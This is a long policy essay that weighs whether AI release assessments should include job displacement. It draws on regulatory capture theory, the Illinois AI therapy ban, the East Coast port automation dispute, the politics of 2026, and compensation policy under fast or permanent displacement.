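Many groups would have a stake in the result of a jobs assessment. A bookkeepers' association would gain if a good accounting model failed, the model's developer would gain if it passed, and a president close to an election might want either result. Critics argue that all of them would try to influence the assessors. If the same officials also judged whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the pressure could affect that judgment too.

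### Why small groups often win

The classic account of this problem is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly serves their interests. Stigler thought this happened because most voters have little reason to learn about most rules.

Suppose a rule keeps AI out of an occupation with 10,000 members. Each year it raises each member's income by $5,000 and costs each of 100 million customers 60 cents. The customers lose $60 million and the members gain $50 million, so the country is worse off. But a member would happily pay $200 toward a lobbying campaign, while a customer would spend more than 60 cents' worth of time reading about the rule. A legislator who votes against the rule would therefore face determined opposition from the 10,000 members and gain almost no support from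 customers.

Stigler expected that any occupation with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. He also noted that groups try to hold back substitutes for what they sell. Construction unions, for example, had used building codes to oppose labor-saving materials.

Since motives are hard to prove, Stigler looked for clues in the details of rules. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the weight of trucks, which protected the roads but also protected railroads from competition. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does no extra damage to a road by stopping at a second station. Across the country, limits were looser where trains mostly made long trips and trucks competed poorly with them. But limits were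 also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were trying to protect the roads.

Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" is probably too strong. An anniversary essay in ProMarket cites it as the main example of his overclaiming. His method of reading the details is still useful for judging particular cases.

### Therapists in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy. Licensed therapists can still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills or keep notes, but the AI may not counsel clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

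When Illinois's licensing department announced the state's ban on AI therapy, it said the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of thousands of behavioral health providers (IDFPR, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the law, and both chambers passed it unanimously. The department also cited evidence of danger to patients, including a news report that a therapy chatbot had advised a fictional former addict to take methamphetamine.

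The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* gives consumer protection as its only purpose, but it contains no test that an AI system could pass. Even if a company ran a clinical trial in which patients did better with its chatbot than with a counselor, Illinois would still forbid the company to offer the chatbot as therapy. Like the rule about the second railroad station, the ban depends on who provides the service, not on how much harm the service does.

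But the law also has an innocent explanation. Licensing laws bar people from practicing without a license too, even if they are gifted counselors. Legislators may also have doubted that anyone could test a chatbot therapist well enough. And the law doesn't protect therapists completely, since it exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

The case shows that members of an occupation can help write a safety rule that also protects their jobs. It doesn't show that jobs were the main reason for the rule, and it is weak evidence about model testing, because Illinois didn't test any models. It also complicates the critics' argument, because the therapists won their protection through a law whose stated purpose doesn't include jobs. Keeping jobs out of a safety framework therefore wouldn't necessarily keep occupational interests out.

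But gating releases on job loss would make such protection easier to win. The therapists had to argue that AI therapy harms patients, which gets harder to argue as chatbots improve. Under a jobs threshold, a better chatbot would threaten more therapists' jobs, so their case for blocking it would get stronger.

Lobbying might also protect workers other than those most at risk. Stigler compared professions and found that the licensed ones, such as dentists and lawyers, had higher incomes and worked for businesses less often. Businesses that employ professionals have a reason to fight licensing, while a dentist's patients are scattered and unorganized. Engineers and accountants, who work in national markets, had only partial licensing. Stigler admitted that his separate statistics on when states began licensing each occupation were "not robust", and his data are more than sixty years old. But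 if the pattern holds, therapists and lawyers would have more influence over a jobs assessment than bookkeepers and translators, whose jobs may be in more danger.

### Cranes at the docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike in October 2024. Its talks with employers later broke down over semi-automated cranes that stack containers. In *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argued that these cranes do 95% of their work without a person and that employers wanted them in order to eliminate jobs. He had some reason to worry, because by his account the arrival of shipping containers had cut the workforce in the Port of New York and New Jersey from 50,000 to 4,500.

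He also argued that the cranes were a matter of national security because automation would expose ports to cyberattack by an adversary such as China. As an example of fragile technology, he cited a gate system fault that had shut a port for hours. Yet in the same article he praised the union's members for adapting to advanced gate systems. The union had accepted the kind of technology that failed but opposed the cranes, which do its members' work.

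This suggests that jobs mattered more to the union than security, but the security argument could still be right. ILA District, a union website, points to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted 17 terminals around the world and forced many of them back to manual work. A port with nobody left to do that work would presumably have taken longer to recover.

The employers' group, USMX (2024), also made a safety argument, saying that ports needed modern technology because it improved worker safety. S&P Global, writing about a federal audit of port automation, gave the example of automated stacking areas, which reduce the risk of people being hit by keeping heavy machinery away from truck drivers and dockworkers. An assessor asked whether the cranes were "safe" could therefore have defended either answer, and lobbying is most likely to work when the evidence is that mixed.

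The two sides settled in January 2025. They said in a joint statement (ILA, 2025) that the agreement protected current union jobs and set a framework for new technology. The contract covers 24,000 workers and raises their pay by 62% over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. Employers can introduce limited automation if they guarantee union jobs.

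The dockworkers won these terms by bargaining openly with their employers, not by capturing a regulator, so the case is only indirect evidence about safety testing. But it shows how readily a group will add a safety argument to a jobs argument.

A supporter of inclusion could use this objection to argue for a separate jobs rating. If a safety process has no place for jobs, people who fear for theirs may present their concern as one about cyberattack, which makes the cyber rating less reliable. A jobs rating would let them make their argument honestly. However, a union that wanted to block a crane would probably still make both arguments.

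### A president with an opinion

In December 2024, President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and then sided with them against port automation. The Maritime Executive's *Donald Trump Supports ILA Leadership in Fight Over Port Automation* quotes him as writing that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused American workers. He also wanted foreign shipping companies to spend their money on dockworkers instead of machinery. Maritime Professional's *Trump Signals Support for ILA Dockworkers* reports that Daggett hoped Trump's support would persuade the employers to drop automation from their proposals.

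They didn't drop it entirely, and Trump had no formal power over the contract. But his statement was a kind of jobs assessment that weighed the money saved against the harm to workers and favored a union whose leaders he had just met. A politician is entitled to do that, and voters can judge him for it. The danger for safety testing is that under gating, a president could present the same preference as a technical finding and use it to block a product.

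A jobs threshold would also give officials a lot of discretion. If nearly every strong model crossed it, the government would have to grant exceptions, and each exception could be worth billions of dollars to a developer. A president could grant one in return for a new data center in a swing state, or make a company that had criticized him wait longer than its rival.

Dario Amodei's proposal to let the government block AI releases tries to prevent political abuse of that power. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's two policy frameworks in June 2026, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model only for the four risks that Anthropic wants developers to test for. Officials would have to take an outside assessment into account, and the law would need safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

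Amodei doesn't discuss adding job disruption to the list, but doing so might weaken the protection against political misuse. Under his scheme, an official who wanted to punish a company would need evidence of one of the four dangers, and a court could check whether that evidence existed. If job disruption were on the list, the official could find such evidence against almost any useful model. The protection is already imperfect, however, because automated research is on the list and the leading developers' models all do some of it.

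The wage insurance and tax incentives that Amodei proposes for slowing job loss would also attract lobbyists, since every industry would want a generous tax credit. But a corrupt tax credit would waste money without making biological testing less reliable.

### Companies that study their own effects

An AI company could influence a jobs assessment because it employs the people who would write it. OpenAI's economic researchers once belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In October 2024 the team's leader, Miles Brundage, said OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving the economic researchers under its new chief economist (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also wrote that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to have problems over research they wanted to publish. Sam Altman had earlier criticized Helen Toner, then a board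 member, for a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, later left and now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR. His staff profile there lists his earlier work on OpenAI's economic research team, where he helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT.

None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed findings about jobs. It makes sense for a chief economist to supervise economists, people change employers for many reasons, and Toner's paper was about safety, not jobs. But the reorganization shows that the company decides whom its economists report to, so a jobs report written entirely in-house would have a conflict of interest even if nobody abused it.

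A developer could abuse the assessment by selectively publishing accurate figures. Suppose it finds that bookkeepers finish invoices 40% faster with its model, and that firms have stopped checking 40% of the invoices the model handles. If the developer could choose which figure to publish after seeing both, it would probably choose the first, because that one makes the model look like a helpful tool, while the second makes it look like a replacement.

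Developers can also capture regulation by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A $2 million assessment would take about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million a year. Even worthwhile rules can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman applied the point to drug approval and the 2010 banking reforms, both of which large firms could handle more easily than small ones.

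This is a reason to keep a jobs assessment cheap. Wan and colleagues' test questions cost little, which suggests that reporting can be cheap.

### The same charge against catastrophe testing

Critics of AI regulation already accuse developers of using catastrophe testing in this way. In June 2026, Axios predicted that people would see Amodei's proposals as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In October, the White House adviser David Sacks attacked what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because it defined frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

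VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big developers could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Anthropic's June framework partly answers his objection, because its minimum for AI revenue or research spending would exempt nearly every startup. That is hard to explain if the aim was to burden small rivals. A later bill could still drop the exemption.

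Sincere fear may also motivate the campaign. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. That belief doesn't rule out self-interest, but it makes it less likely that the campaign is purely commercial.

If the risk of capture were enough to exclude a domain, it would also exclude the domains that developers already assess. A critic therefore needs to show that the risk is greater for jobs, and there is a fairly good argument that it is. No profession earns more when a model fails a biological test, so the main people with a stake in the result are the developer, its competitors and the government. A jobs test would also give hundreds of occupations and their employers a stake. Its results would be easier to distort, because people can reasonably disagree about how much job loss is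 too much, while hardly anyone wants novices to be able to make pathogens.

### Job politics after the midterms

The wider worry is that concern about jobs could take over AI policy. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (early 2025) gives three reasons to expect this. Voters notice when they or people they know lose work. They care about it when they vote. Political parties also have long experience of promising to protect jobs, so they could quickly reuse old policies, from job guarantees to bans on automating certain tasks. It would then be hard to get attention for arguments about catastrophe that have no obvious connection to employment.

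Anton Leicht thinks people who campaign for AI safety face an awkward choice. They could ally with workers who want to slow AI down, as some did when they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for a California safety bill, SB 1047. That might win them popular support but would make it harder to persuade officials who favor technology. They could instead ally with those officials and risk sharing the blame for job losses. Or they could stay out of the fight, but then neither side might care enough to pass their proposals.

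Adding jobs to safety frameworks would bring campaigners closer to the first option, even if the people who proposed the addition only wanted to measure job effects. Leicht doesn't recommend any of the three options, and his analysis isn't a reason to keep jobs out, since staying neutral has drawbacks too.

Events have partly borne him out. Job losses were a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, but catastrophe is still part of the argument in Washington. On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman all published calls for limits on AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen's account of these appeals is about whether people can keep control of AI, and Sacks's reply was about costs to small companies.

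Leicht also predicted a split in Trump's coalition between populists who want to protect jobs and technology investors who want to build AI quickly. Both tendencies appear in these cases, since Trump sided with the dockworkers over cranes and Sacks opposes new burdens on AI companies. A jobs threshold might therefore be strict or meaningless depending on which side had more influence with the president at the time, which would make it a poor basis for release decisions.

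AI executives don't currently look especially powerful. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House had come to see them as a serious political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company. There is also suspicion on the left, where Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

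If developers were trying to capture Congress, they had not succeeded by December. Their unpopularity creates a different risk. A politician could win votes by punishing an AI company, and a failed jobs test would be a convenient opportunity to do so. The lack of legislation also leaves developers free to sell most of what they build.

### Who gains when jobs stay off the list?

Stigler's theory also applies to missing rules. A few developers, each with billions of dollars at stake, write their own frameworks. The people who might want those frameworks to cover effects on jobs are far more numerous and harder to organize. A bookkeeper may not know that next year's model will do most of her work. A student who will never get a first job in accounting has no employer or union, and she has no reason yet to think of herself as a victim.

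Companies that buy AI to save on wages would join developers in wanting jobs left out of safety assessments. So the interests that favor leaving jobs out are at least as well organized as those that favor including them. A list of assessment domains that omits jobs therefore isn't neutral, though this doesn't prove that developers omitted them for selfish reasons. The concern that unions could influence an assessment also applies to developers, who could influence the decision not to have one.

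Several features of an assessment could make it harder to steer:

| Design | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tests and measures before assessing any model | A developer picking the most flattering figure | Lobbying over the original choice |
| Publish on fixed dates | A government holding back bad news until after an election | Selective quotation of the results |
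| Report without gating | An occupation winning a ban, or officials trading exceptions for favors | Using the figures to campaign for a law |
| Give the work to a statistical agency | A developer burying its own findings | A government cutting the agency's budget or replacing its head |

There is also a practical case for the agency. In his June essay, Amodei pointed out that governments have kinds of data that Anthropic lacks, and suggested that they expand their economic statistics to track displacement by AI. An agency could test every occupation on the official list, so that no profession could use lobbying to get itself added or removed. It would still depend on developers for early access to models and for data on how customers use them. Anthropic wants governments and industry to make sure that independent evaluators of catastrophic risks have enough funding and access, and a statistical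 agency would need the same.

Removing the power to block a release would probably reduce the risk of political capture more than any of the other changes. The 10,000 workers in the earlier example could afford an expensive campaign to make a model fail its assessment if that kept AI out of their occupation. If failing led only to a published figure, they would have much less reason to pay for the campaign. They could still use the figure to ask for a licensing law, but legislators would have to vote for it in public, as they did in Illinois.

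## Would the objections hold if AI displaced workers quickly and permanently?

The case against a jobs domain depends partly on the assumptions that AI will displace workers slowly and that its gains will exceed their losses. If bookkeepers lose their work over fifteen years, a legislature has time to debate wage insurance, watch the employment figures and correct its mistakes. If other people gain more from AI than the bookkeepers lose, there is enough money to compensate them. AI could advance in a way that makes either assumption false.

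### Employment in late 2026

The evidence so far mostly points to slow change, except for young people starting office careers.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, made the estimate in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. According to the researchers, employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

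The estimate measures a gap from a trend, not the number of jobs AI has eliminated. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so many of the people affected may be working elsewhere. A Brookings review describes research finding that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) quotes New York Fed economists who think remote work has added to young graduates' difficulties.

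Payroll records give a stronger reason to suspect AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended their earlier analysis to June 2026. Between November 2022 and that month, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

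But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss. The researchers present the figures as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. It found no change in earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Most users did move the time they saved to other tasks. However, the data end in December 2024, before the much stronger models of the next two years. The comparison would also miss a fall in hiring at every firm, for example if employers held off because they expected better models.

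Few American employers say AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it (summarized in Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

These figures are not enough to predict what happens next. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts the main forecasts into three camps. The "alarmed" think AI will replace much white-collar labor within about a decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades. The "excited" think AI will create more opportunities for human work than it eliminates. The camps disagree mainly about how soon AI will do many jobs reliably and how much demand for new work will grow. A slow start is compatible with all three views. Tawil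 points out that the patient camp could be right for some years, until a breakthrough removed whatever had held adoption back.

One piece of the patient camp's evidence is already out of date. In April, Tawil could cite a best score of 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index as a sign that AI still failed at complex work. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The higher score weakens the argument that models can't do the work, but it doesn't show that firms will reorganize quickly.

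Even Dario Amodei, the best-known person warning of job loss from AI, has wavered. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. A month later he was again warning of lasting job loss.

### Fast displacement and permanent displacement

Speed and permanence cause different problems. Once the numbers settle down, the extra people out of work at any time equal

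workers displaced per year × average years without work

Suppose AI displaces 3 million American workers a year, out of a labor force of about 170 million:

| How long they stay out of work | Extra people out of work | Share of the labor force |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5 million | 0.9% |
| Two years | 6 million | 3.5% |
| They never work again | 15 million after five years, and rising | 8.8% |

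Existing programs could probably handle the first case. The second would feel like a serious recession. In the third, the number keeps growing as long as displacement continues, so a temporary program can't solve the problem, however generous it is.

How long people stay out of work depends partly on whether they can do the jobs that remain. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs (range 6 million to 16 million). They think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A bookkeeper, for example, might see hundreds of nursing vacancies but need years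 of training to qualify for one.

### Wage insurance without a job

Opponents of a jobs domain usually offer economic policy in its place. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals are a good example of such policy because they vary with the unemployment rate. At around 5% unemployment, the company recommends investment accounts for citizens, wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff, and training grants, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. At 10%, Anthropic would prioritize expanded unemployment insurance. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, Amodei expects many people would need long-term income support.

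These measures suit some kinds of job loss much better than others:

| Measure | Worker who finds a new job within two years | Worker who never finds one | Graduate whom no firm hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better statistics | Show which occupations need help | Show how much support will cost | Show where junior vacancies are disappearing |
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of the lost pay | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, because she has no old wage |
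| Retention incentives | May delay the layoff | Help only while the government keeps paying | Do nothing, because she has no job to keep |
| Income support | Covers the gap | Works if the funding lasts | Works if it doesn't depend on past earnings |

Tawil cites research in which wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers displaced by trade. But the insurance tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, so it can't help someone who has no job to take.

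Retention incentives are expensive when AI costs much less than workers. The firm in the earlier example replaces clerks who cost $50,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000 a year per clerk, so it would need a tax credit of $40,000 a year per clerk to keep them. For 3 million such workers, the credit would cost $120 billion a year. The government would probably pay more than that, because it couldn't easily exclude firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

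Anthropic accepts that tax policy works only "on the margin". It cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that American businesses can immediately deduct the full cost of an AI system but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. Fixing that imbalance would be sensible however quickly AI displaced workers, but it wouldn't close a gap of $40,000.

Worker training has a weak record. Tawil describes research on a major American retraining program whose benefits faded, in part because the skills it taught became obsolete. Rapid progress in AI would make this worse, since new models might have the skills that workers learned to complement earlier ones.

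The graduate is the hardest case for these policies, because the clearest losses so far are in hiring. Wage insurance and retention incentives would not help her, and neither would American unemployment insurance, which generally depends on past earnings. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. His plan would help her, and it could work even if AI displaced office workers permanently, provided that people could still do useful work elsewhere.

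Governments can send out money quickly in an emergency, but a program that depends on each person's old and new wages needs records and software built beforehand. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for about four months. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate individual amounts. Windfall Trust notes that Anthropic's measures also rely on earlier improvements in economic statistics and unemployment insurance.

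Amodei is pessimistic about this preparation. In his essay on Anthropic's June proposals, he worries that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

### Who would pay?

In the earlier clerks example, society lost $1 million in a year when the clerks were idle. If they never work again, that loss recurs every year, and the change permanently fails the compensation test.

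A firm that replaces a worker with AI and produces the same amount as before saves her wage minus the cost of the AI. Whatever the wage and the cost, that saving is too small to replace her lost pay in full. Counting only money, the winners can fully compensate people who never work again only if AI also adds new output worth at least as much as it costs to run.

Anthropic expects plenty of new output. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), it describes the central challenge as sharing the gains widely, not stimulating growth. If that is right, those who gain from AI could afford to compensate the workers it displaces. If AI mostly did existing office work more cheaply and the displaced workers stayed idle, the gains would be too small to compensate them in full. Anyone who expects both permanent mass unemployment and easy compensation is therefore assuming extraordinary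 growth.

The government would also have to decide whom to tax. Amodei suggests financing a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Paying 10 million people $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion annually, more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the gain from AI may also go to companies other than AI developers. In the clerks example, the developer receives $1 million a year, while the firm and its customers keep $4 million. In that case, a government that taxed only AI developers would miss most of the gain, so it would also need to tax the businesses that use AI or the people who buy from them.

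That helps some countries without their own AI developers. If a hotel chain in Portugal replaces its clerks with an American model, $1 million a year leaves the country, but the $4 million saving stays with the chain and its guests, and the Portuguese government can tax part of that saving.

A country that sells office work to foreigners is in a much worse position. Suppose an American insurer closes its call center in Manila and uses AI instead. The Philippines loses the wages and the income tax on them, and its government has no local gain to tax because the insurer, its customers and the AI developer are all in the United States. Amodei writes mainly about American policy and thinks most of his recommendations are relevant elsewhere, but a tax on AI companies would not help the Philippines unless Americans agreed to send the proceeds abroad. That seems unlikely, given how little Congress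 spent on Americans who lost their jobs to trade.

### When workers lose their influence

A country with enough money still has to choose to share it. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on taxes on wages have a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, people might keep the vote but lose much of this influence, and institutions could gradually stop serving them.

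The political influence of pensioners doesn't show that people would keep theirs if hardly anyone's labor mattered. Politicians are afraid to cut pensions even though pensioners don't work, but pensioners vote in societies that run on other people's labor.

Lasting unemployment could also lead to the kind of accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh described in 2025. It could erode tax revenue and public trust until society collapsed after a shock, such as a major cyberattack, that a healthier society would have survived.

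Both arguments require broad and lasting displacement, and nothing in the 2026 employment figures comes close to that. If such displacement did occur, critics could no longer treat job loss and catastrophe as separate categories. The result would arguably meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has similarly spoken of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). RAISE US's partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

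Lost political influence would also fit OpenAI's fifth criterion better than lost wages do. A government can remedy lost wages by replacing them, but people who had lost their political influence might have no way to make a government provide a remedy.

### The objections under these conditions

The argument that legislatures should handle job loss would weaken the most. Legislatures, not developers, would still control taxes, insurance and public jobs. But the argument assumes that legislatures have time to act and enough money to redistribute, and that voters can make them do it. Fast displacement would leave them less time, and permanent displacement could reduce both the money available and voters' power over them. It would then be reckless for a developer to say that unemployment was the government's job while keeping its own forecasts private.

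The objection about what customers pay for would not weaken. A model would be no better at distinguishing a user who wants to clear a backlog of invoices from one who wants to dismiss his bookkeepers. Faster displacement would also mean firms were eager to buy the capability, so a developer that withheld it would lose more business to rivals.

A general slowdown is the nearest substitute for a safeguard. According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic supports slowing AI development if displacement outpaces the economy's ability to adjust, provided the slowdown applies equally to all firms. Delay would be worth more to workers in these conditions. A 90-day delay was worth about $1,000 to a worker who would eventually recover much of her pay, but it would be worth almost $15,000 to someone earning $60,000 a year who would otherwise never earn again. A slowdown would also hold back medical research,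 Maria's invoices and everything else the models do, so it makes more sense as an emergency law than as a threshold in one company's framework.

Fast displacement would weaken the dilution argument, because critics could no longer say that a jobs assessment distracts evaluators from more serious problems if unemployment might itself destabilize a country. But models that could replace office workers that quickly would probably also be good at AI research and cyberattacks, so the people who test for catastrophic risks would be at their busiest. It would be sensible to hire and train labor economists before then, because a developer that waited for the emergency would have to borrow staff from its weapons and cyber teams.

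Political capture would become a greater danger. Millions of frightened workers would have a stake in the result, developers would have more revenue to protect, and a president might want to suppress bad figures before an election. This strengthens the case against gating, and even plain reporting could face new opposition from the government. But leaving jobs out of the assessment wouldn't prevent political conflict. Tawil finds that even most of the excited camp want governments and others to monitor AI's effects on work, so that a limited shock doesn't set off a wider backlash.

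Early warning would become much more valuable. Suppose a legislature needs two years to set up a program for displaced workers. If AI displaces 300,000 people a year, 600,000 lose their jobs before help arrives, and a year's notice would bring help in time for 300,000 of them. If AI displaces 3 million a year, the same notice would bring help in time for 3 million.

The unemployment rate would rise too late to serve as this warning. By the time it went from 5% to 10%, another 8.5 million Americans would be out of work. The rate also doesn't capture a graduate who gives up on accounting and takes a job in a café. Tawil wants researchers to watch earlier indicators, including how well AI does real work and how fast firms adopt it, and to decide in advance which levels should trigger stronger government action. This proposal is close to tracking, with the government preparing the response. Under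 these conditions, the World Internet Conference experts' scheme would go further, calling for tests before release.

Some of these warnings would be false, because a high test score doesn't mean that employers will act on it. If a labor ministry drafted a wage-insurance bill in response to a false warning, it would waste a few months of its staff's time, whereas a regulator that blocked the model would deprive every customer of a useful product.
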